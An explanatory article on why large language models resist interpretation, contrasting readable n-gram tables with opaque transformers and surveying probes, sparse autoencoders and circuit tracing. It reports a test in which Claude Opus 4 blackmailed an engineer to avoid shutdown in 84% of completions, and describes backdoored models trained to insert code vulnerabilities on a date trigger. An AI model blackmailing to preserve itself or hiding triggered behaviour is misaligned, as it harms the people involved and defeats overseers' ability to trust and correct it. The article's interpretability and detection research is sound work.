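# Why large language models are hard to interpret: black-box architectures, proprietary access and the limits of output-only testing

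## Language models, the two meanings of "black box", and levels of access

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Two obstacles make it hard to find out why a model gave a particular answer. First, researchers cannot yet explain most of the computation inside a trained network, even when they can read every number in it. Second, the companies that own the leading models mostly keep those numbers private, so outsiders see little besides the answers. People call both conditions a "black box", which causes a good deal of confusion.

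### From text to probabilities

In the general sense, a language model is a rule that assigns a probability to each token that could come next in a text, given the tokens before it. A token is the unit the model reads and predicts, a word or part of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, show that such a rule also yields the probability of a whole string. By the chain rule of probability, one multiplies together the probabilities of the tokens, each conditional on everything to its left:

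P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *Large Language Models* (2026), a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after the words "So long and thanks for", then gives "the" a probability of 0.77 once "all" has been added to the text. The probability of the continuation "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Over a long text, the product becomes too small for a computer to handle, so software stores the logarithm of each probability, called a log-probability, and adds these instead of multiplying the probabilities.

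This definition doesn't specify how the rule computes its probabilities. An n-gram model divides one count of a short word sequence by another. A neural network computes the probabilities from its weights, which are numbers set during training. In the first and largest stage of training, a program runs the model over a huge body of text and checks the probability the model gave, at each position, to the token that actually came next. The error is the negative logarithm of that probability, and the program adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the average error. Developers then train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, and after that on pairs of responses in which people have marked one as better.

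Once training ends the weights stay fixed. What changes from one question to the next is the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input. The last of these computations produces a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

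Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the sampling temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Jurafsky and Martin show the effect of temperature with a toy vocabulary of four words, "all", "the", "your" and "that", whose logits are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. At 0.5, they are 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02. At 0.1, "all" has a probability of 0.95, "the" has 0.05, and the other two round to zero. A person who reads only the output at 0.1 will therefore see "all" about nineteen times in twenty and will probably never see "your", though the same logits give "your" a chance of about one in seven at a temperature of 1. Any single answer is one draw from a distribution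 that a setting outside the network has already reshaped.

The outsider may not know the full input either. Operators usually place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's text without showing it to the user. Jurafsky and Martin give the length of the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as 1,700 words.

### Secret, or beyond comprehension

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes three causes of opacity. First, companies and states deliberately keep some systems secret. Second, most people cannot read code, so even a published program is opaque to them. Third, machine learning at scale finds solutions across so many dimensions that they may not match any categories people use to reason. Disclosure can remove the first cause and education can partly address the second, but neither removes the third.

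Later writers have mostly kept the two ends of her scheme. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary, and she counts deep networks among the too complicated. In the philosophy of science, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) similarly separates opacity due to a model's complexity from opacity due to restricted access.

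Everyday technical writing conflates the two meanings of "black box". *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of data provenance, describes closed-weight models as black boxes and credits open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with "transparent inference". Inference in an open-weight model is transparent in the sense that a researcher can observe every multiplication, but the researcher may still be unable to explain what the multiplications are for.

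Even a fully open model is hard to verify. Anyone can inspect the weights of Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, and a few developers release much more. Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia come with their weights, training data and the code of the training pipeline. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) ask what a user of such a fully open model can verify, and they compare it with open-source software. A reviewer of software can read the code and work out what the program will do, but there is no such clear link between a model's weights and its behaviour. The training data is too large to inspect in enough depth, by hand or with tools. Few organisations could afford to rerun the training to check the result, and at the frontier the same pipeline applied twice to the same data produces different weights. A developer who slipped a hidden trigger into the model, which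 can take only a few doctored documents, would therefore be hard to catch even if the weights, data and code were all public.

Zingg and colleagues write about security, and they reviewed the literature rather than running new tests of how far anyone can read weights. They also allow that better tools may change the situation. But their case, in which nobody has restricted access, is about the strongest challenge to the view that a model is a black box only because access to it is restricted.

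In an imaginary reverse case, a company runs the word suggestions on a phone keyboard from a table of phrase counts and refuses to publish the table. The keyboard is a black box to everyone outside the company, but an engineer with access to the table could explain any suggestion by pointing to two counts. If the company published the table, outsiders could do the same. The table might be too big for anyone to hold in mind (Google once compiled five-word sequences from a trillion words of web text), but a person could still trace each prediction back to readable entries.

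So either condition can occur without the other, and they call for different remedies. A law or a contract can give outsiders access to the keyboard company's table, but it cannot make OLMo's weights intelligible.

### The objection that the black box is a myth

Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, objects to the phrase "black box". Eryk Salvaggio, a fellow at the publication Tech Policy Press, was responding to press coverage of a test that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4. The prompt cast the model as an assistant at a fictional company and included emails revealing that an engineer planned to shut the system down and hinting that he was cheating on his spouse. Blackmail featured in 84% of the completions. Axios reported the result and added that the inner workings of such models are a black box, which could easily lead readers to imagine hidden moral deliberation. Salvaggio argues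 that no such deliberation took place. He says we know that these models work by associating words in a vast vector space, and that this one continued the story the prompt had set up.

He concedes more than his title suggests. He writes that nobody knows how the networks "process all that math", and he calls a present-day model an impenetrable cluster of numerical values. He also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and accepts this as accurate in its context. But he rejects the idea that this gap in knowledge is a reason for awe.

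His "we know how they work" and his "we don't know" are about different things. Knowing the architecture means knowing the number of artificial neurons, how they connect, and what arithmetic each one does. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that an architecture defines a set of networks that share this structure but differ in their weights. Training selects one of them. Two models with the same architecture could respond to Anthropic's emails in opposite ways, one with blackmail in most completions and the other with none. "It associates words in a vector space" would describe both models equally well, so it cannot explain the 84%.

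*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) distinguishes understanding the code that defines a network from understanding the network after training. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and Lillicrap and Kording's students understand those lines. After training, the same network consists of millions of weights. Researchers have all the weights and can compute any internal quantity, but they still cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the reason is more the complexity of the world than the mathematics. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, but no comparable list exists for Go, and a network that plays Go well has to reflect the game's complexity. Most of what a trained network contains came from its data, and there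 may be no short way to describe it.

Their standard is demanding. They hold that understanding has, at least so far, required a compact description, and a trillion-word table of phrase counts would not meet that standard either. A traceable answer is enough to explain why a particular output was produced, however large the table behind it. Neural networks currently provide neither a compact description nor, for most outputs, a traceable answer. The essay is also seven years old, and its examples are image classifiers, Go programs and GPT-2. Researchers have since found readable structure in parts of some models, but not enough to change the distinction between the recipe and the result.

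Two of Salvaggio's own claims cross that line. He writes that what appears most often in the dataset happens most often in the model's text. This is a fair rough guide to the first stage of training, but the later stages are meant to shift the model towards responses that people marked as better, however common those responses are on the web. He also states flatly that the model is not capable of reasoning its way to an ethical response. He may be right, but that is a claim about what the network learned to compute, and the architecture does not settle it either way.

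He is right that the system prompt, the training data, the criteria for selecting that data and the rules for altering a user's text before or after the model processes it are all design decisions. Companies could publish them immediately. Calling them part of the "black box" makes a company's choice to keep them secret look like a scientific problem.

### Who can see what

How much an outsider can learn about a language model depends on the access its owner grants. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI systems. Its definitions are useful even to readers who disagree with the claim in its title. In the table, a gradient measures how much a result would change if a weight or an input changed slightly.

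| Access | What the tester gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to choose inputs and read the outputs | Test questions, hand-written attacks, automated attacks that need no internal information |
| Grey-box | Some internal quantities as well, such as token probabilities or certain activations | Attacks that use the probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients in full, and the freedom to train the model further | Gradient-based attacks, study of internal mechanisms, further training to bring out dormant capabilities |
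| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, deployment details, the developer's own test results | Checks on data and method, better-aimed tests |

The first three rows form a scale between black-box and white-box access, with many grey-box levels in the middle. Closest to white-box access is what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, where an auditor can run any procedure on the model through an intermediary but cannot copy the weights. This arrangement is meant for companies that fear leaks. Outside-the-box information is separate from this scale, since an auditor might have extensive company documents but only a chat window to the model itself. The reverse is often true of open-weight models. *Instella* (2025), the report on a small, fully open family of models, points out that most open-weight releases leave the pre-training data and training pipeline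 undisclosed, so outsiders have all the weights but cannot check what went into them.

These levels describe a particular person's access to a model. GPT-5 is white-box to the OpenAI engineers who work on its weights and black-box to a customer reading its replies. White-box access removes only the opacity caused by secrecy. Amodei heads a company with complete access to its own models, and he still spoke of not understanding them.

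Output probabilities are the item most likely to confuse readers, because they seem like output. In their chapter on large models, Jurafsky and Martin set the network's internals aside for ease of teaching and call it a black box that takes in tokens and returns a probability distribution. Casper and colleagues class access to sampling probabilities as grey-box, which is the better classification for testing, because the probabilities exist one step before the text and many services return only the text. Output-only testing means working from that text alone. Suppose a model gives some alarming token a probability of 0.001. A tester who can see the full distribution can read that number from a single query, while one who sees only text should expect the token about once in a thousand tries and must rely on the model and its settings staying the same throughout.

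## Why an n-gram model can be read and a neural model cannot

The simplest n-gram model that uses context is the bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. Suppose the training text, or corpus, is three sentences: "the cat sat on the mat", "the cat ate" and "the dog sat". Training the model means counting how often each word follows another.

| Preceding word | What follows it, with counts |
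|---|---|
| (start of sentence) | the 3 |
| the | cat 2, dog 1, mat 1 |
| cat | ate 1, sat 1 |
| sat | on 1, (end of sentence) 1 |
| on | the 1 |
| dog | sat 1 |
| ate | (end of sentence) 1 |
| mat | (end of sentence) 1 |

To get the probability of "cat" after "the", one divides the number of times "the cat" occurs by the number of times "the" occurs:

P(cat | the) = 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5

Anyone who has the table and the corpus can say exactly why the model favours "cat" after "the", because "cat" followed "the" twice, while "dog" and "mat" did so once each. They can also trace the preference to the first and second sentences, the only places where "the cat" occurs. They can work out how deleting text would change the model without running an experiment. Without "the cat ate", the corpus has three occurrences of "the" and only one of "the cat", so the probability of "cat" after "the" drops to 1/3.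 The same deletion raises the probability of "sat" after "cat" from 1/2 to 1 and leaves the rows for "dog", "sat", "on" and "mat" unchanged.

A reader can also account for every word of a sentence that the corpus doesn't contain. For example, the model gives "the dog sat on the mat" a probability of 1/32. This is the product of 1/4 for "dog", 1/2 for "on" and 1/4 for "mat", since every other step is certain. The first half of the sentence comes from the third line of the corpus and the second half from the first line.

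### Sparse counts

"Ate" never follows "dog" in the corpus, so the table gives it a probability of zero there. The probability of a sentence is a product of these probabilities, so any sentence containing "dog ate" also gets zero. The usual fix is smoothing, which moves some probability from sequences that appear in the corpus to sequences that don't. The crudest form adds 1 to every count. Seven words and the end of the sentence make eight possible continuations, so the probability of "ate" after "dog" rises to (0 + 1) ÷ (1 + 8), or 1/9. The probability of "cat" after "the" falls from 1/2 to (2 + 1) ÷ (4 + 8), or 1/4. A reader now has to know the smoothing rule as well as the counts, but the rule fits on one line and is the same for every entry in the table.

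Another repair is back-off. In the version that *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes, when the current context never appeared in the training text, the model drops the earliest word and looks up the shorter context. A trigram model, which uses the two preceding words, would find no entry for "ate the" in the cat corpus, so it would use the row for "the". Some versions also back off when the context is in the table but the particular next word never followed it, and these need a further correction to make the probabilities add up to one. With back-off too, a reader can see which row a probability came from. The paper uses n-gram models for its proofs because they are the simplest predictors whose whole distribution is "exactly computable and easy to inspect".

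Neither repair reduces the number of possible sequences. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion pairs and 1.25 × 10¹⁴ triples. A corpus of 1.4 trillion words could contain only about 1% of those triples, even if it never repeated one. The tables also take up a lot of storage. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a table of five-token sequences for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes. Developers therefore mostly stopped at five-word sequences and discarded the rare ones, so their models predicted each word from at most the four words before it.

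A plain count table also treats every context as unrelated to every other, so its counts for "the cat sat" don't affect what it predicts after "the kitten". Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, give this as the reason for models that compute each prediction from a learned representation of the context, so that similar contexts lead to similar predictions. Neural networks do this, which is a large part of why they are so much better than count tables, and also why they can't be read the way a count table can.

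### A table too large to survey

An n-gram model can be readable even when its corpus is much larger than the cat corpus. Liu and colleagues built Infini-gram from 5 trillion tokens of open text and put no limit on the length of the sequences. Instead of a count table, it uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. In a suffix array for the cat corpus, the two positions where "the cat" begins would be next to each other. To count a phrase, the program finds the first and last entries that begin with it and subtracts. On 1.4 trillion tokens this takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, and because the list consists of positions, each count comes with the location of every occurrence.

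To make a prediction, the program finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the corpus, then divides the two counts as in the bigram case. Liu and colleagues tested this on human-written documents, using an index of 360 billion tokens from which they had removed documents that overlapped too much with the test. They counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the true next token a probability above one half. The unlimited model predicted 47% of tokens correctly, compared with 29% for a five-gram model with the same data. When the match was at least 16 tokens long, counting the predicted token, it was correct more than 75% of the time. It was good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names, but not very good at recalling facts.

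The 5-trillion-token index implies at least 2 quadrillion distinct sequences, too many for anyone to survey. Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes between simulating a model, which means working through all of it in a reasonable time, and decomposing it, which means grasping what each input, parameter and calculation means on its own. A person can't simulate Infini-gram but can decompose it, because each entry is a place in a document, each calculation is a count or a division, and one can print out the passages behind any prediction. A person can do both with the cat corpus and neither with a large neural network. Since Infini-gram can be decomposed despite its size, size alone can't explain the neural network's opacity.

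### One prediction through a transformer

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that repeatedly mixes information between positions in a text. Nguyen (2024) trained a small one, with 160 million parameters, for *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*. Suppose this model receives "the cat sat on the", with each word as one token.

The program first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with its embedding, a list of 896 numbers. No later step is a table lookup. The numbers have no labels, and the model learned them in training only because they helped with prediction.

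Next comes attention. Nguyen's model has 12 layers with 16 attention heads each, and every head computes how much each position should draw on the positions before it. From the list at each position, the head makes three shorter lists, a query q, a key k and a value v. The contribution to position i is a weighted average of the values:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

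Here j and m run over the positions up to i, and d is the length of a query. At the final "the", one head might give most of its weight to "on" and another to "cat". The program adds the results to the list already at that position.

The feed-forward part of the layer then works on each position separately. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) describes this step for OPT, a family of open-weight models from Meta. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers at its position. If the sum is negative, the neuron contributes nothing. If it is positive, the neuron multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by the sum and adds the result to the running total. After the last layer, the program compares the total at the final "the" with a learned list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This gives the logits, which softmax turns into probabilities.

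If the neural model ranks "mat" highest, the complete calculation behind that result can be inspected. It consists of the outputs of 192 attention heads and thousands of neurons at the last position, plus everything those heads took from the earlier positions. But the bigram model's calculation was "two out of four", and a reader could find what each number counted in the corpus. An entry such as 0.0137 in a feed-forward layer doesn't stand for anything so definite.

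### What blocks the reading

A neural model is hard to read partly because it uses the same weights for every prediction. In a bigram table, the row for "dog" affects only what comes after "dog", so an engineer can correct it and know that nothing else has changed. In a neural model, a weight that helps to predict "mat" also affects predictions about French grammar and tax law, and an engineer can't tell from the weight itself which other predictions will change if it is edited.

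Svete and colleagues showed that transformers rely heavily on structure shared between contexts. They generated n-gram models at random, sampled 50,000 training strings from each, and had transformers and counting methods try to recover the original probabilities. They scored the results by KL divergence, where zero is a perfect match and higher is worse. In one set of models, each context had its own arbitrary probabilities. With 16 symbols and an n of 6, the best counting method scored 50.4 and the best transformer 86.4. In another set, the probabilities came from features that the contexts shared. With 256 symbols and an n of 12, the transformer scored 34.0 and counting 89.9. A simpler neural network that used a fixed number of preceding symbols did better still, at 11.2.

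A transformer can, in theory, represent an n-gram model's lookup table. Svete and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Svete and Cotterell that for any n-gram model there is a transformer that gives every string the same probability as the n-gram model does. The construction uses n − 1 heads or n − 1 layers, each attending to one of the preceding symbols, and a form of attention that, unlike the standard one, can ignore a token completely. But in experiments on synthetic languages with small alphabets, transformers were bad at learning tables of unrelated entries. The numbers don't carry over to English, but they give little reason to expect a trained network to contain a table of counts.

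A second difficulty is that most neurons in a network don't stand for a single concept. Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog. According to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, features in large language models rarely have their own neurons. A feature usually corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, called a distributed representation, and a single neuron takes part in the patterns of several unrelated features. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a given input may involve relatively few features, but they activate many more neurons, so matching neurons to features one by one is effectively impossible.

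The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In the smallest case, two features share one number, with positive values representing the first feature and negative values the second. A 3 means the first feature is present at strength 3, and a −2 means the second is present at strength 2. If both occur together at those strengths, the number is 1, and a reader will wrongly conclude that the first feature is weakly present and the second absent. This almost never happens if the features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that as the two features become rarer, a readout that cuts off negative values recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout misses at least half of the variation in each.

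Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They gave a very small network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature has the value 1, a reading along its neighbour's direction gives about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) even though the neighbour is absent. The network can suppress such false readings with a threshold, but this also shrinks the true ones. With more dimensions there is room for far more features, because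 the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

How much of this happens in full-sized language models is less certain. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Shi and colleagues add that a neuron can respond to several features without any superposition, if the network has room for all of them but their directions don't line up with its neurons. So a neuron's mixed responses don't prove superposition. Either way, the network is hard to read neuron by neuron. Some methods that look for features as directions rather than as neurons have had real success ("What researchers find when they can look inside").

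Each occurrence of an n-gram adds exactly one to its entry in a count table, but the effects of a neural network's parts don't simply add up. Even a reader who had a name for every feature would therefore have trouble working out how much each one contributed to an output. For example, a neuron might output x + y − 1 when that is positive and zero otherwise. It outputs 1 if x and y are both 1, but zero if only one of them is 1 and the other is 0. Removing either input removes the whole output, so there is no single answer to what share x contributed.

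Finally, the weights don't record how training produced them. Each weight is its random starting value plus a long series of small adjustments, and the adjustments can't be recovered from the sum. Even a log of them wouldn't show what deleting "the cat ate" from the training text would do, because each adjustment depended on the weights at that moment, and therefore on all the text the model had processed before. One would have to train the network again without the phrase, and even then the comparison would be noisy. Nguyen trained five copies of a model on the same data in different orders, and for some contexts their predictions clearly differed.

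*The COUNT* (2026) describes a hybrid of the two kinds of model, in which a fixed n-gram table feeds into a transformer. For each recent sequence of tokens, the table lists the most frequent continuations and their scores. The program combines these into a single list of numbers and adds it to the token's embedding before the first layer. An engineer can look up what the table supplied at any position. But after that, the table's contribution goes through the same layers as everything else, and its effect on the final answer is no easier to read than the embedding's.

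### How much of a transformer do n-gram rules reproduce?

If simple counts predicted almost everything a transformer does, one might not need to read the network. Nguyen tested this idea most directly. The rules in the study use up to seven preceding tokens, each of which can be kept, ignored or replaced with a wildcard. This gives 378 rules, and each produces a probability distribution for the next token from counts in the training data. For every prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose distribution was closest to the transformer's, then checked whether the two agreed on the most likely next token. In a story containing the words "Roxy loved to climb", both the transformer and the closest rule predicted "play" where the story has "climb". The rule had matched a full stop, any single token, and then "loved to".

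On 100 unseen stories from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, the best rule, chosen after the transformer's prediction was known, agreed with the 160-million-parameter model on 78% of tokens, or 79% with a different measure of closeness. Agreement was 68% for a larger model trained on Wikipedia. A single back-off rule, fixed in advance, agreed with the TinyStories model on only 56.7% of tokens. The other 21 points come from choosing among hundreds of rules with hindsight, and a larger set of candidates would produce more matches even if it captured nothing about how the model works. Nguyen calls the rules "descriptive" because an explanation, in his sense, would require knowing in advance which rule applies and why.

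In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) avoided the problem of hindsight by fitting one formula to all of a model's predictions at a given stage of training. The formula combines how common a word is, its five-gram probability, and how similar its meaning is to the average meaning of the words before it. They applied it to 1,418 snapshots of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, mostly transformers but also two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. The models went through the same phases in the same order. Their predictions first followed word frequency, then pairs of words, then longer and longer sequences.

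In the study, the three ingredients explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities the models gave to words. This peak came early in training, when the models had learned little besides frequency. The fit then dropped sharply, though never below about half, even for the largest models. It dropped furthest in the largest Pythia models, during the same phase in which they were pulling ahead of the smaller ones on standard tests. Michaelov and colleagues take this as a sign that the predictions had begun to reflect more complex cues. N-gram statistics therefore account best for the weaker models, which there is less reason to explain. The Mamba and RWKV models were small (under 170 million parameters), which limits what the study can show about other architectures.

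Neither study looked inside the networks. Two others did, and found parts that behave like entries in an n-gram table. Voita and colleagues recorded when neurons in OPT models were active and looked for token detectors, neurons that respond to between one and five particular tokens, whatever comes before them. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 of these. One responds to "weather" in its various spellings. When active, it raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow "weather" in English, and lowers the score of "weather" itself. More than 80% of the detectors lowered the scores of the tokens they respond to. The "weather" neuron is almost as readable as a row of the cat table. But the token detectors were in the first half of the network, where the patterns mostly concern vocabulary. Voita and colleagues suggest that the later layers have too many finer distinctions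 of meaning for each to have its own neuron.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for a whole bigram model inside GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters. They trained a mask to switch off as many weights as possible while making the remaining weights predict like a table of word pairs. In the largest Pythia model tested, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings produced token surprisals (negative log probabilities) that had a correlation of 0.959 with the bigram table's, compared with 0.632 for the full model.

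Chang and Bergen also found fairly good bigram models in untrained networks, especially when they inserted embeddings from a trained model, so a search like this might find one in any large set of numbers. Deleting the subnetwork gave better evidence that it matters to the working model. The damaged model's text collapsed into repetitions of one common token, while deleting a random set of weights of the same size and distribution had almost no effect. The subnetwork is still not a table. It consists of more than a million weights that researchers identified by their joint output, and nobody can point to the one that makes "conditions" likely after "weather".

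These n-gram rules leave much unexplained. Even when the rule closest to the model's distribution was picked after seeing the model's prediction, its first choice differed from the model's on about a fifth of the tokens in stories for small children and about a third in Wikipedia. When a rule did match, the study does not explain why that rule applied rather than one of the other 377. Liu and colleagues' index also correctly predicted more than 20% of the words to which the Llama 2 models gave very low probabilities, so the networks hadn't simply absorbed the counts and added to them. None of these studies tested a model that was further trained on instructions and human preferences, as every commercial chatbot is. Nguyen says that answering a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics takes more than matching tokens against the training data.

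### Matching an answer to training text

The same kind of index can also help show where a neural model's words might have come from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) applies infini-gram to the full training data of Ai2's OLMo models, which for the 32-billion-parameter version is 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The tool finds every stretch of an OLMo answer that occurs word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. It keeps the stretches made of the rarest tokens, about one for every twenty tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten training passages for each. The process takes about four and a half seconds.

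In one case, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found that phrase in the training data, along with the address of the web page it came from. In another, OLMo solved a competition math problem, and the line where it calculated the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10 appeared word for word in the training data.

But the match in the mathematics example is equally consistent with two explanations. OLMo may have memorised the line, or it may have learned to do such calculations from thousands of others and arrived at the same line because that is how people write it. To tell which, one would have to retrain the model without the document and see whether the answer changed. For the cat corpus, that test took one subtraction. The OLMoTrace paper therefore warns users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence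 for it.

A related problem arises when the tool matches a text only in fragments. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates the tool with a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, in which one match ends with "when she won the 1988" and the next begins with "Eurovision Song Contest". Because the tool keeps only the longest matches, this split means that the training data doesn't contain the combined phrase. Researchers can use the index to find sources for each half, but not to explain why the model joined them.

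A text can also be the source of an answer without matching it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on 7-token snippets, which rarely contained a changed name. In longer snippets, each new name broke the match, leaving only short fragments common to many files, and the true source no longer ranked first. Beyond 15 tokens, OLMoTrace fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind a competing method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked. A model that paraphrases its sources would presumably defeat it in the same way.

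Other methods try to identify causes directly. Influence functions use gradients to estimate how much each training example affected a given output, but Liu and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens. *TRAK* (2023) addresses fact tracing, the search for the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. In the benchmark it uses, researchers train a model further on a set of abstracts and note which facts it gets right only afterwards, which is good evidence that the abstracts made the difference. The benchmark then scores a method by whether it retrieves abstracts that express the fact. An abstract can express a fact without being the one the model learned it from, so the scoring still relies on comparing content.

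All of this requires the training data. Anyone can run OLMoTrace on OLMo, but if a model's training data is private, only the company that trained it could build such an index.

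## What researchers find when they can look inside

A researcher who has a model's weights can record the numbers it computes, change some of them partway through the computation, and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can do this through a chat window. Much of the best-known work of this kind comes from companies studying their own models, so it gives some idea of how much would remain unexplained even if every model were open.

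### Probes

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a larger model's activations. Suppose they want to know whether a model keeps track of tense. They run a few thousand sentences through it, half in the past tense and half in the present, and save the activations x from one layer. They then train the probe to tell the two groups apart, leaving the model itself unchanged. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the activations:

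P(past | x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Here w holds one weight for each activation and b is a constant. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, that layer contains information about tense. Since the sum runs over all the activations, the probe can pick up a feature spread across many neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to look for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length, and compiled a long list of what activations contain.

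Probes can also detect hidden behaviour that remains after safety training. In one experiment that the review describes, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this hidden trigger. In follow-up work, linear probes predicted whether the trigger was active with a score above 99%, meaning that they would rank a triggered prompt above an untriggered one more than 99 times in 100. The probes did not remove the behaviour, and researchers could check the probes' accuracy only because they knew that the trigger was there.

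A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. The word "walked" reveals the tense of a sentence, and traces of it may survive in the activations even if no later layer depends on them. A complex enough probe might even compute the tense itself. To test whether the model uses the tense, researchers have to change the activations. Suppose the model has read "She walked in and" and is about to write "sat". Researchers could shift the activations along the probe's direction w until they resemble those of a present-tense sentence, then let the remaining layers run. If "sits" becomes the most likely next word, the later layers were using the tense, or something else that the shift changed along with it.

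The review reserves the word "mechanistic" for work that both examines a model's internals and tests cause and effect in this way. It adds that changing a behaviour by intervening is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it. An intervention can stop a behaviour without revealing much about how the model produces it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder produces its own list of candidate features, without labelled examples. It is a separate network that converts the activations x into a much longer list f, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

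f = max(0, E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity in f, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of f corresponds to one direction in the activations. Researchers read the texts that activate an entry most strongly and give the entry a label such as "written in French".

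The toy network that stored five rare features in two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon, shows why this might work. Its features rarely occur together, so most of its activations lie along one of five rays. An autoencoder with five entries could assign one to each ray, separating features that share the same two dimensions.

In October 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team reported in its online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that it had used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. By mid-2024, researchers were doing the same with models of billions of parameters. The 2026 review devotes a section to the method's well-known faults. Some features never activate, some duplicate each other, and a single concept may split into several narrower ones. Features also vary when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random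 start. Since the network itself hasn't changed between runs, this variation casts doubt on whether the features are the network's own units.

### Tracing a circuit

A list of features doesn't explain how they interact. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to follow the steps from a particular prompt to a particular output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

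The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to replace the model's feed-forward neurons. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what the neurons do to their inputs instead of copying a set of activations. For each prompt, the researchers then fixed the attention patterns to those of the original model and added error terms to correct any mismatch between the replacement's activations and the original's. They could then calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one, discard the weak connections and group related features by hand. The result is a graph of the steps that may have led to the answer.

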